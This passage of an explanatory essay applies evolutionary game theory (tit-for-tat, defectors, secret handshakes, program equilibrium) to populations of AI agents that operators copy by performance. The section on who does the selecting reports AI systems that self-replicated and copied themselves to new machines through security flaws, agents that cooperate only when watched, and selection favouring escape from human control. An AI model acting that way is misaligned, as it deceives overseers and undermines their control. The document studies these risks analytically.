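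Small populations again put TFT at a disadvantage. The bracket is positive only if the number of rounds exceeds 5N/(2N−4), which is about 2.78 for the firm of twenty. At 2.75 rounds, the firm would therefore run AllD slightly more than half the time. Between 2.78 and 3.42 rounds, selection opposes TFT's takeover of the firm, but the firm still runs TFT for longer than AllD.

Strong selection can change the result even in a very large population. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the product of fitness ratios then depends on the average logarithm of each type's fitness, taken over all possible shares. Variation lowers this average, so of two types with the same average fitness, the one whose fitness varies less prevails. In a game of 2.5 rounds, TFT and AllD both average 4.5, but TFT's payoff ranges from 1.5 among defectors to 7.5 among its own kind, while AllD's ranges only from 2.5 to 6.5.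 At w = 1, TFT therefore needs about 2.75 rounds to prevail, instead of 2.5. Fudenberg and colleagues also give a game (a = 16, b = 8, c = 1, d = 24) in which type B loses although it is risk-dominant and pays best when everyone adopts it.

This complication comes from the assumption that fitness rises linearly with payoff. If fitness rises exponentially, the logarithm cancels the exponential. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2009), in *Mutation-Selection Equilibrium in Games with Multiple Strategies*, report that the sign of the bracket then determines which of two types is more common at any selection strength and mutation rate. Risk dominance is therefore a fairly robust guide to which of two types prevails in large populations.

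### What happens when AllC can arise too

Retraining could also turn a TFT agent into an AllC agent. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations in which all three types keep arising, and found that they go round in a cycle:

1. TFT takes over a population of defectors, by the route already described.
2. AllC, which behaves just like TFT there, spreads through the TFT population by luck alone (drift).
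3. AllD invades the AllC population, and the cycle starts again.

Imhof and colleagues found that the population can spend almost all its time at TFT, even though AllD is the only strict Nash equilibrium in this game.

Fudenberg and Imhof's method extends to three types because a newcomer meets only one resident type at a time. Six pairwise fixation probabilities determine the rates at which the population moves between the three uniform states. In the firm of twenty, with ten rounds and w = 1, a lone TFT agent has a 12% chance of taking over a population of AllD, and a lone AllD agent has a 44% chance of taking over a population of AllC. TFT and AllC each have the neutral 5% chance of replacing the other. A lone AllC agent never displaces AllD, since it earns nothing. The second row of this table shows the resulting long-run shares when all mutations are equally likely. The other rows show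 the shares for other settings, and percentages are rounded.

| Setting (w = 1, rare mutation) | TFT | AllD | AllC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, 10 rounds, AllC excluded | 99.95% | 0.05% | – |
| 20 agents, 10 rounds | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 20 agents, 10 rounds, TFT pays 1 point per game | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| 100 agents, 10 rounds | 80% | 19% | 2% |
| 1,000 agents, 10 rounds | 43% | 57% | under 1% |
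| 1,000 agents, 20 rounds | 90% | 10% | under 1% |

Although AllC rarely lasts long, its arrival raises AllD's share five-hundredfold. AllD can almost never invade a TFT population directly, but AllC can drift in, and AllD can then displace AllC.

The third row subtracts a small amount from TFT's payoff, which is reasonable because a TFT agent has to record and look up what each partner did last. AllC then no longer has to rely on drift, because it gets a slightly higher payoff than TFT wherever everyone cooperates. Mistakes have a similar effect. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* considers a population of 100 players who sometimes err. It finds that a lone TFT player takes over an AllD population with probability 0.013, just above the neutral 0.01, and that AllC then easily invades TFT because it avoids the repeated retaliation that mistakes set off between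 TFT players.

TFT loses the population through drift, at a rate of 1/N per newcomer, and regains it by taking over AllD. As the fleet grows from 20 to 100 agents, drift becomes five times rarer while TFT's chance of taking over AllD falls only threefold, from 12% to 4%, so TFT's share rises. From 100 to 1,000 agents, its share falls because drift becomes ten times rarer but the chance of takeover drops more than fiftyfold, to 0.07%. In a fleet that large, TFT must reach about sixty agents by luck before selection favors it over AllD.

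Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, prove a general version of this pattern for a set of types that includes a fourth type, described below. If the number of rounds is fixed and the population grows without limit, AllD's share of the time approaches 100%. But for any range of population sizes above a certain minimum, conditional cooperators have nearly all of the time if the game is long enough. The 2005 paper stated a similar observation without proof.

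The table assumes mutation is extremely rare. In a neutral population of 1,000, a successful takeover lasts about a million replacements, so the figures for that fleet size hold only if new types arise less often than once per million or so replacements.

The cycle can also arise without chance. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) model the same three types in an infinite population where mutants appear at a constant rate and playing TFT reduces a player's payoff. For some combinations of mutation rate and payoff reduction, the shares of the three types settle into a permanent oscillation.

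García and Traulsen raise a different objection, that this set of three types is biased towards cooperation. Two of the three always cooperate with each other and with their own kind, so without selection a population would spend two thirds of its time cooperating. TFT's 68% at twenty agents is therefore better evidence than the combined 75% for the two cooperative types, because without selection the figures would be 33% and 67%.

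### Why pairwise rules do not settle contests among three types

Antal and colleagues show that, under weak selection and with rare mutation, a type's long-run share depends on the sum of its leads over all the others, where A's lead over B is the square bracket in the time ratio. For the ten-round game in the firm of twenty, TFT leads AllD by 130 and AllC by 0, and AllD leads AllC by 320. The sums are therefore 130 for TFT, 190 for AllD (320 minus 130) and −320 for AllC. AllD comes first, although it loses to TFT head to head, because its lead over AllC is so large.

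With three types, each type's share is about 1/3 plus w/9 times the sum. At w = 0.001 that gives AllD 35.4%, TFT 34.8% and AllC 29.8%. AllD is therefore narrowly first under weak selection, although the same firm runs TFT 68% of the time at w = 1. The order changes because strong selection removes AllC almost as soon as it takes over, and TFT displaces AllD more often than AllC displaces TFT. Under weak selection, each type is present about a third of the time, and AllD's large profits from AllC count in full.

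TFT also needs a much longer game once AllC can arise. Against AllD alone, it needed 2.78 rounds in the firm of twenty. With AllC possible, it needs more than 10N/(N−12) rounds to have a larger share than AllD. That threshold is 25 rounds for the firm and 10 for a very large population. In a firm of twelve or fewer, no number of rounds is enough.

Antal and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a simpler version of the game, in which cooperating has a cost for the player and a benefit for the partner. When TFT and AllD are the only types in a large population playing ten rounds, TFT has the larger share if the benefit is more than 1.22 times the cost. Adding AllC raises that threshold to 2.33 times the cost.

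Their result also covers frequent mutation, which matters if a firm retrains most of its copies. Suppose each copy takes a random type with probability u. For the payoffs used here, in a large population and with w well below 1/N, TFT has a larger share than AllD if the number of rounds exceeds

10 + 5Nu.

With 1,000 agents and u = 1%, the number of rounds needed is 60, or 110 in the Wright–Fisher process, where 2Nu replaces Nu. Frequent mutation hurts TFT because it keeps all three types present. When the three are equally common, AllD earns more than TFT. Its payoffs from one ten-round game against each type total 74, compared with 69 for TFT, and the five-point difference stays the same in longer games.

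Adding a third type can change which of two types is more common, even when one always earns more than the other. Antal and colleagues consider a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperators earn 10 from each other and 1 from defectors, while defectors earn 11 from cooperators and 2 from each other. With only these two types, defectors are more common at any mutation rate. The third type, loners, refuse to play, so they and anyone paired with them earn 0. Loners are the least successful type, but under weak selection with rare mutation, their presence makes cooperators the most common. Cooperators displace loners much more easily than defectors do, because two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn only 2 each. This advantage outweighs the one point more that defectors earn against either cooperators or defectors. If Nu (population size times mutation probability) rises above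 2, defectors are again the most common.

When mutation is rare, pairwise probabilities are still the right inputs. But no single pair determines which type prevails, because a type's long-run share also depends on how often other types arise and how those types fare against each other.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is a conditionally cooperative strategy, like TFT. It cooperates first, repeats its last move if that move earned R or T, and switches if it earned P or S. If one of two WSLS players defects by mistake, the victim earns S and switches to defection, while the offender earns T and defects again. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection, whereas two TFT players would still be retaliating.

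WSLS also exploits AllC. After defecting by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns T and keeps defecting. AllC therefore can't drift into a WSLS population as it can into a TFT population. But WSLS is weak against AllD, because it switches back to cooperation every second round and AllD exploits it each time.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, compare the two in an endlessly repeated game with occasional mistakes, in the limit of rare mutation and a large population. They again use a cost of cooperating and a benefit to the partner. The type that ends up with nearly all the time depends on which types are available:

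| Types available | Which type prevails |
|---|---|
| AllD, TFT | TFT, if the benefit exceeds the cost |
| AllD, TFT, AllC | AllD |
| AllD, WSLS | WSLS under weak selection, if the benefit is over 3 times the cost |
| AllD, WSLS, AllC | the same |
| AllD, WSLS, AllC, TFT | WSLS at any strength of selection, if the benefit is over 2 times the cost |

The threshold of 3 is the point above which WSLS risk-dominates AllD, meaning that it earns more against an even mix of the two. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of B, WSLS earns B−1 per round against itself and −1/2 against AllD, while AllD earns B/2 against WSLS and nothing against itself. WSLS therefore earns more against the even mix if B − 1.5 > B/2, which means B > 3. Under strong selection the threshold rises to about 3.6.

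TFT lowers the threshold to 2, even though it holds the population only briefly. It displaces AllD far more easily than WSLS can, and WSLS can then take over from TFT or from AllC. Once established, WSLS only has to resist AllD, which requires B − 1 > B/2, or B > 2. Imhof and colleagues calculated the shares for a population of 10,000. With a benefit of 2.5, WSLS holds the population 96.5% of the time, AllD 3.4% and TFT less than 0.1%. With a benefit of 2, AllD holds it 92% of the time and TFT less than 2%. A developer who looked only at which agents ran most of the time could easily conclude that TFT had played no part.

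Without mistakes, TFT prevails over WSLS instead. Fudenberg and Imhof (the 2008 paper) analyse the same four types in an endless game without mistakes. If R is more than the average of T and P, large populations spend two thirds of their time at TFT and one third at WSLS. These two types and AllC all cooperate with one another, so they replace each other only by drift. A TFT population that drifts to AllC is soon taken over by AllD and then returns to TFT, so WSLS replaces TFT only when the population drifts directly from TFT to WSLS. A WSLS population can be replaced by drifting to either TFT or AllC, and this happens twice as often. If R is no more than the average of T and P, as with the payoffs used here (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1), AllD easily takes over WSLS, and populations spend almost all their time at TFT.

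For AI agents, it therefore matters how often a bargain fails by accident, for example because a tool call times out or one agent misreads a message. Frequent accidents favour types that recover quickly, and TFT's success against AllD does not show how well it recovers.

Adding one more type can change the result again. Generous tit-for-tat behaves like TFT but forgives a defection with a fixed probability. With a benefit of 2 and a forgiveness rate of one in ten, the population plays generous tit-for-tat 67% of the time in the 2007 calculations, and AllD's share falls from 92% to 30%. With a benefit of 3, the population plays WSLS practically all the time, whether or not the generous type is available. The result can therefore depend on which types are included, which is one reason to choose them with care. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for doing so.

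## How strong is selection on AI agents, and how large are their populations?

The one-third rule assumes that payoffs hardly affect copying, and the effect must be smaller when N is larger. The derivation replaced each product of fitness ratios with 1 minus w times a running total of payoff gaps, which is accurate only if w times the total is small. In the ten-round game, TFT's gaps over AllD add up to 130 points in the firm of twenty, so w must be well below 1/130, or about 0.008. In a fleet of 1,000, they add up to 7,480 points, so w must be well below 0.00013. Even at w = 0.00013, sixteen extra points of payoff raise an agent's fitness by only about 0.2%.

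A copying rule that produces weak selection in a small team can therefore produce strong selection in a large fleet. The strength of selection depends on N times w times a typical payoff gap, and different weak-selection results stop holding at very different values of this product.

### The order of limits

Theorists usually want both a small w and a large N, and the result depends on which limit they take first. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, work out both orders for the Moran process. If w shrinks to zero first and then N grows, the one-third rule follows. If N grows first while w stays fixed, a lone A's chance of taking over goes to zero whenever b is no greater than d. The neutral benchmark of 1/N also goes to zero, but Sample and Allen show that when b is below d, A's chance shrinks faster and ends up below the benchmark.

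AllD is a strict equilibrium against TFT, so b is always below d, by one point with the payoffs used here. For any fixed w, there is therefore a fleet size beyond which selection opposes TFT's takeover, however long the game and however low the barrier. In the ten-round game the exact Moran formula gives these sizes:

| Intensity of selection w | Fitness advantage of AllD over a lone TFT agent | Selection favours TFT's takeover up to about |
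|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 900 agents |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 1,700 agents |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 10,000 agents |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 95,000 agents |

The barrier is one seventeenth of the population in every row, far below a third. But in a population of 900 that is 53 agents, and TFT earns less than AllD until it reaches that number. With 10,000 agents at w = 1, the barrier is nearly 600 agents, and a single TFT agent takes over only about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ trials.

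For small w, TFT loses its advantage in the ten-round game when Nw reaches about 95. In a four-round game, where the barrier is one fifth, it loses its advantage at about 12. In the firm of twenty, the weak-selection inequality requires more than 3.42 rounds, so four should be enough. But at w = 1, a lone TFT agent in the four-round game takes over only 4.0% of the time, below the neutral 5%. With five rounds, it takes over 6.3% of the time.

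Risk dominance is a more robust criterion. Sample and Allen find that in both orders of limits, A replaces B more easily than B replaces A if a + b exceeds c + d. When only TFT and AllD compete, TFT therefore still holds a large population most of the time over a long enough period. But that period may be too long to matter in practice, because results by Benaïm and Weibull, cited by Fudenberg and colleagues, imply that a large population stays close to the path of the replicator dynamics for a long time. A fleet of 10,000 defectors would therefore keep defecting, and the firm would have changed its models, its agents' tasks and probably its business long before TFT's long-run advantage mattered.

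### Rankings under stronger selection

When three types compete, their order by long-run share under weak selection can change when selection becomes only slightly stronger. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, show that the order of two types can also change as selection strengthens if each game has more than two players. For three or more types, they cite known examples in which the order changes with the strength of selection.

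In the firm of twenty with TFT, AllD and AllC, the ranking depends on selection strength even though each game has only two players. AllD came first under weak selection, and TFT came first at w = 1. By the exact fixation probabilities, the lead switches at w ≈ 0.004 (Nw ≈ 0.08), where the firm spends about 39% of the time in each of the two strategies. The one-third rule therefore gives the right direction for the ten-round game over a thousandfold range of Nw in which the weak-selection ranking of the three types is already wrong.

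A ranking built from pairwise comparisons can also fail under strong selection. Fudenberg and colleagues add a third type to their game in which the risk-dominant type loses. One type then earns 24 against its own kind, more than either rival earns in any match, and risk-dominates both rivals. Yet large populations spend almost all their time made up of a different type, which earns only 16 against itself.

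Researchers already use Fudenberg and Imhof's rare-mutation method to rank trained game-playing agents. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced one such ranking method, α-Rank, in 2019 and applied it to versions of AlphaGo and to agents that play poker and simulated football. α-Rank starts from the payoff of each agent against each of the others. It treats each agent as a type, assumes that newcomers are equally likely to be of any type, and ranks the agents by their long-run shares. One advantage is that it can handle cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whereas a simple league table hides them. In α-Rank, α is the intensity of selection and is unrelated to the α in the minimum population size. Fitness rises exponentially with α times payoff, and users normally raise α until the ranking stops changing.

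That practice has a drastic effect in the ten-round game. A population of twenty agents with TFT, AllD and AllC available spends 61% of the time at TFT when α = 1, 34% when α = 2 and less than 1% when α = 5, where it spends nearly all the rest at AllD. TFT agents earn less than defectors until there are three of them, and the chance that TFT spreads that far from a single agent shrinks exponentially as α grows. The drift from TFT to AllC, which lets AllD back in, stays at one in twenty for every α. Without AllC, TFT would rank above AllD at every α.

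The same firm ran TFT 68% of the time at w = 1, which shows that w = 1 is not the strongest selection possible. At w = 1, the defectors have a 13% fitness advantage over a lone TFT agent. Their fitness is 3.4 times the TFT agent's at α = 1 and more than 400 times at α = 5. Whether selection on AI agents is strong therefore depends on how much more likely an operator is to copy a better earner.

### How operators copy agents

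Some programs that evolve prompts or agents pick parents by a lottery weighted by performance, much as the formulas assume. Another common method ranks the agents, deletes the bottom half and duplicates the top half. If luck doesn't affect payoffs, this is about as strong as selection can be, because a one-point lead counts as much as a hundred-point lead.

Suppose the firm does this with the ten-round game. Two TFT agents among eighteen defectors average 10.1 points while the defectors average 10.4, so both TFT agents are in the bottom half and the firm deletes them. Three TFT agents average 11.2 while the defectors average 10.6, so the firm duplicates all three, and three rounds of copying take them to six, then twelve, then all twenty. The barrier is now a sharp threshold between two agents and three, much as it is in an infinite population. A single TFT agent has no chance of taking over,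 but a developer who introduces three at once is certain to succeed.

Luck in the earnings makes the cutoff less sharp. Suppose each agent's recorded total is normally distributed around its true average, with a standard deviation of σ points. When σ is large, a one-point lead makes an agent about 0.8/σ more likely than average to be in the top half. This number serves as the selection strength w. Copying only the top tenth raises it to about 1.75/σ, so the stricter cutoff only roughly doubles the strength of selection.

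Given these figures, truly weak selection seems unlikely in a firm that copies agents according to their earnings. For the weak-selection ranking of TFT, AllD and AllC to hold among twenty agents, σ would have to be several hundred points, in a game where most totals lie between 9 and 50. An operator who judged agents on a single noisy week might come close to a σ that large, but not one who averaged over thousands of bargains.

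Users who imitate successful peers fit the theory better. If a user compares two assistants' earnings and switches with probability 1/(1+exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other assistant's lead, the ratios in the Moran formula become exp(−β times the newcomers' lead). α-Rank uses the same exponential form, with α in place of β. A user facing a ten-point lead switches 52% of the time at β = 0.01 and almost always at β = 1. Real users also switch because of price, habit or advertising, which has the same effect as lowering β unless those reasons are correlated with one type of assistant.

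### What counts as one of the N?

A firm could run 10,000 agents from ten prompts, all on one underlying model. In the Moran process, one copying decision changes the type of one individual, so the population size N is the number of units the operator can replace separately. If the operator can replace a single running agent and leave the others alone, N is 10,000. If editing a prompt changes every agent that uses it, N is ten. If the firm moves every agent to a new model that overrides the prompts, N is one, so there is no population inside the firm and the competitors are the models on the market.

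Counting prompts instead of agents reduces N and also strengthens selection. Suppose 10,000 agents run on ten prompts, with 1,000 agents on each, and each agent's earnings have a standard deviation of 100 points. If the operator judges agents individually and keeps the top half, a one-point lead in expected earnings raises an agent's chance of survival by about 0.8%. If the operator instead judges prompts by their agents' average earnings, the standard deviation of that average is only about 3 points (if the agents' luck is independent), and the same lead raises a prompt's chance of survival by about 25%. N falls a thousandfold, and selection becomes about thirty times stronger.

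Agents that share a prompt can also play one another, whereas a lone newcomer in the Moran process never plays itself. A new TFT prompt that runs a tenth of the fleet is already above the 6% share at which TFT outscores defectors. Its agents average 11.1 points from the first week, and the defectors average 10.4. In the ten-round game, a new TFT prompt starts above this barrier whenever the fleet is divided equally among sixteen or fewer prompts. TFT then avoids the initial disadvantage that makes invasion hard, so its takeover is no longer unlikely.

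The model family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face record ancestry, and the number of models in them is a poor estimate of the population size N. Uploading a model there doesn't remove another, and a model that nobody runs plays no games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the individuals are the simulated users, so a user who switches assistants changes the count by one, however many conversations the assistant holds.

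At the top level are the few model families that large laboratories maintain and replace wholesale. With N around five, chance alone gives each newcomer a 20% chance of taking over, and customers choose largely on ability and price. Sample and Allen give the formula for a newcomer whose fitness is always 1+s times the residents':

ρ = [1 − 1/(1+s)] / [1 − 1/(1+s)ᴺ].

In the firm of twenty, a 10% fitness advantage for any reason gives a newcomer a 10.7% chance of taking over. That is close to the 12% that TFT gets from the ten-round game at w = 1. If a new model spreads because it is better at writing code, its way of treating partners spreads too. To match the residents' fitness at w = 1, a lone AllD agent among TFT agents would need to be about twice as attractive to copy for other reasons. At w = 0.01, it would need to be only 13% more attractive.

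Better records would help identify the unit on which selection acts. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, model merges and adapters (small sets of weights added to a fixed model), so that regulators can tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Combined with data on each agent's earnings, these records would show which unit the operator replaces and how strongly earnings affect copying. Researchers could then estimate the population size N and the selection strength w instead of assuming them.

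### Who does the selecting?

So far an operator has copied the agents that earned most. A dispute that began in *PNAS* concerns whether people will keep control of that choice. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper there on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

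The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks AI is much further from the second scenario. He and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich had argued earlier that AI systems are domesticated. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) recounts their view that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more people direct it with foresight, and that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI, because buyers may want docility. They agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

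Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. A moth's deceptive markings, by contrast, spread because they help the moth survive and breed. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning works on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face survival pressures.

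If that is right, a payoff in a game between agents counts as fitness only if somebody copies agents according to their payoffs. The firm of twenty does this by copying high earners. If a firm instead copied agents for their customers' ratings, TFT's earnings would matter only where they affected the ratings. So the numbers a, b, c and d should be the operator's scores, which can differ from what the agents earn.

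The difference can decide whether a breeder gets cooperators or defectors from the same agents playing the same game. Suppose the operator's score gives 80% weight to an agent's own earnings and 20% to its partner's. A TFT agent that meets AllD in the ten-round game earns 9 and its partner earns 14, for a score of 10. Two defectors also score 10 each, so the barrier is zero, and with these weights it is zero for any number of rounds. If partners' earnings count for more than 40% of the score, even AllC scores higher than AllD against every opponent. But if the operator ranks agents by how far they beat their partners, TFT scores −5 against AllD and 0 against itself, while AllD scores 5 against TFT. AllD then does better whatever the share of TFT and however long the game.

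In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) doubt that breeders can be so sure of what they select, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by appearance and behaviour for millennia. This comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because dogs do not become harder to assess as breeders improve them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research likewise writes in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that animal breeding made most species easier to control, while selection for intelligence may make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

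In the formulas, an agent that cooperates whenever the operator is watching has the same score as TFT. It can therefore drift into a TFT population as AllC does, and each newcomer has the neutral 1/N chance of taking over. Increasing w won't prevent this, because selection can't act on a difference that the score leaves out.

In the ecosystem scenario, payoff counts as fitness without any operator if agents can turn their earnings into copies of themselves, for instance by renting computers. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves to new machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

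Even there, the payoff from bargains would be only one part of fitness. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control. A defector that copied itself twice as fast as its rivals could spread among TFT agents despite its poor earnings. The population size, N, would not be held constant either. If successful agents multiplied into the hundreds of thousands, a lone conditional cooperator would be in the situation Sample and Allen describe, where a large population protects the defectors already there.

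## Do agents that cooperate only with their own kind have an advantage?

A TFT agent learns a partner's type by playing against it, so it loses a point to every defector. An agent that could tell in advance whether its partner was a copy of itself could avoid this loss by cooperating with copies and defecting against everyone else.

*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) describes a "secret handshake" in a population stuck in an equilibrium with low payoffs. A mutant appears with a signal that doesn't lower its payoff. It plays like the residents against anyone without the signal, so it loses nothing. With partners that carry the signal, it switches to the behaviour with the higher payoff.

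### A type with no barrier

Let type A be a copy-only cooperator and type B be AllD, and let them play a single round. Two copies earn a = R each. In every other pairing both players defect, so b = c = d = P. Since d − b is zero, the invasion barrier is zero too. The weak-selection inequality reduces to

R(N−2) > P(N−2),

which holds for every N above 2. In a population of two, the newcomer has no copy to meet and is exactly neutral.

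TFT needs repeated games to gain an advantage, but a copy-only cooperator doesn't. In the firm of twenty at w = 1, a lone copy-only agent takes over 19% of the time, however many rounds each game lasts. A lone TFT agent takes over 12% of the time with ten rounds and 4% with four. The copy-only agent's relative advantage over TFT is greater in larger fleets. Among 1,000 agents, it takes over in about 3.4% of attempts, which is 34 times the neutral chance, while TFT in the ten-round game takes over in 0.07%. The copy-only agent's chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the fleet grows, so it stays well above the neutral chance of 1/N.

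Copy-only cooperators are also very hard to displace once established. At w = 1, a lone AllD agent takes over a firm of twenty of them about once in 670,000 attempts.

### When recognition costs something or fails

Real recognition is unlikely to be free or perfect. Suppose each copy-only agent pays a cost k per game to check its partner. Two copies recognise each other with probability q (both do or neither does), and an agent mistakes a defector for a copy with probability e. The payoffs become

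a = qR + (1−q)P − k

b = eS + (1−e)P − k

c = eT + (1−e)P

d = P.

Putting these into the one-third rule's condition, a + 2b > c + 2d, and cancelling P leaves

q(R−P) + 2e(S−P) − e(T−P) > 3k.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 2q − 6e > 3k.

A given rise in e therefore does three times as much damage as an equal fall in q. Under the one-third rule, two thirds of an agent's partners count as residents. The copy-only agent loses one point with each mistake, and it can make that mistake with two thirds of its partners. Each mistake also gives the defector four extra points, which a defector can collect from one third of its partners. Most of the damage therefore comes from what defectors gain, not from what the copy-only agent loses.

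For the firm of twenty, the exact weak-selection condition is 36q − 123e > 57k, which is slightly stricter. The table shows the highest recognition cost, in points per game, at which selection still favours the copy-only type:

| Chance q that copies recognise each other | Chance e of mistaking a defector for a copy | Highest cost k, large population | Highest cost k, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
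| 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 10% | none | none |

Retraining lowers q if descendants can no longer recognise one another, and a defector that imitates the copies raises e. Even if agents always recognise copies and lose no payoff by checking, an e above one third removes the advantage. Checking uses up a smaller share of the payoff in longer partnerships, because an agent can check once and then benefit over many rounds. But any positive k or e puts b below d again, so defectors are protected in a large enough fleet, as they are against TFT.

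### Mimics

If a defector carries the signal, e = 1 and the condition can't hold. In the single-round game, copy-only cooperators cooperate with this mimic, just as AllC would, and at w = 1 a single mimic takes over the firm 44% of the time. Robson therefore concludes that the handshake can bring only temporary cooperation to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999), handshakers invade a population of defectors, mimics invade the handshakers, and then a group with a different handshake invades the mimics. This working paper finds that cooperation occurs half the time on average as the probability of mutation goes to zero. The 2001 journal version states only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time. In the firm of twenty, takeover chances of 19% for handshakers and 44% for mimics would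 give cooperation about 30% of the time if mimics and usable new handshakes arose equally often.

They may well not arise equally often. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, study agents that recognise each other by arbitrary tags, in the cost-and-benefit version of the game. Cooperators are more common than defectors if the benefit exceeds the cost by a factor of more than

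1 + 2u/v.

Here u is the rate of mutations that change the strategy but not the tag, which is how a cooperator's descendant becomes a mimic, and v is the rate of mutations that change both, which can found a new group with a secret tag. If the rates are equal, the benefit must be three times the cost. *Efficiency and stochastic stability in normal form games* (Man, 2012) assumes that changing both is an order of magnitude rarer than changing one. If v is a tenth of u, the benefit would have to be 21 times the cost.

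Frequent changes to the tag can therefore help cooperators, even though they make some copies unrecognisable. Kroumi (2026), in *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, finds this in a Wright–Fisher population under weak selection, where agents become smoothly less likely to help a partner as the distance between their tags grows. In this model, sharper discrimination always makes it easier for selection to favour cooperation. Rare tag mutation strongly inhibits cooperation, and frequent strategy mutation also makes it harder to maintain. Retraining that changes how agents look lowers q, but it can also lower e by separating cooperators from the defectors that share their tag.

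Reciprocity can also protect against mimics, which carry the signal but always defect. Suppose a type plays TFT with partners that carry the signal and defects against all others. Ordinary defectors can't exploit this type, so it still faces no barrier when it invades them. In the ten-round game, a mimic earns 14 from each member of the type, while members earn 30 from one another. The mimic takes over the firm only about once in 15,000 attempts, the same as AllD against TFT. This fits Robson's claim that the handshake makes cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated game. However, agents that carry the signal and always cooperate could still spread by drift, and mimics could then invade.

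### Handshakes made of moves

Agents without a visible tag can use their opening moves as one. The tournaments of Knight and colleagues include Collective Strategy, which cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. It then cooperates with partners that opened the same way, for as long as they cooperate, and defects against everyone else. When two copies meet, they each lose two points by defecting in the second round instead of cooperating. In a ten-round game, Collective Strategy's barrier against AllD is one fifteenth, slightly higher than TFT's one seventeenth.

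Over ten rounds, Collective Strategy earns 28 against itself and 16 against TFT, while TFT earns 11 against Collective Strategy and 30 against itself. Collective Strategy's barrier against TFT is therefore 14/31, or about 0.45, so weak selection opposes its takeover of a TFT population. Weak selection opposes the reverse takeover even more. If these were the only two types and mutations were rare, the firm at w = 1 would run Collective Strategy about eight times as long as TFT, even though the firm earns less from it.

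Knight and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated Moran populations in which strategies were copied in proportion to their total payoff. In populations of fourteen, Collective Strategy resisted a lone newcomer 99.8% of the time on average, compared with 92.9% for a neutral resident, but it ranked only 23rd of 164 strategies as an invader. Most of the residents it had to invade were not plain defectors, and its early defection provoked many of them.

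Such a handshake can evolve without anyone designing it. Knight and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to train small finite state machines (programs that switch between a fixed set of internal states) to take over a population when they start as half of it. Two of the three machines evolved handshakes, and they ranked second and third for resistance, behind Collective Strategy. The third evolved no handshake. It was the only one trained with noise (a 1% chance that a move goes wrong), but it also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population, so noise may not be the reason. Knight and colleagues do suspect, though, that handshakes break easily when moves can go wrong.

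### Reading the partner's code

Mimicry works because an agent can keep the signal and change the behaviour. Software agents can prevent this by using the program that determines their behaviour as the signal. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate even in a single round. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most P, so neither gains by deviating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls such programs CliqueBots.

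A CliqueBot has exactly the payoffs of the ideal copy-only type, with e at zero, provided it can read the code its partner will actually run. But its q is fragile, because renaming a single variable in one copy makes two otherwise identical agents defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoid this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* with programs that act on what they can prove about each other. These can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

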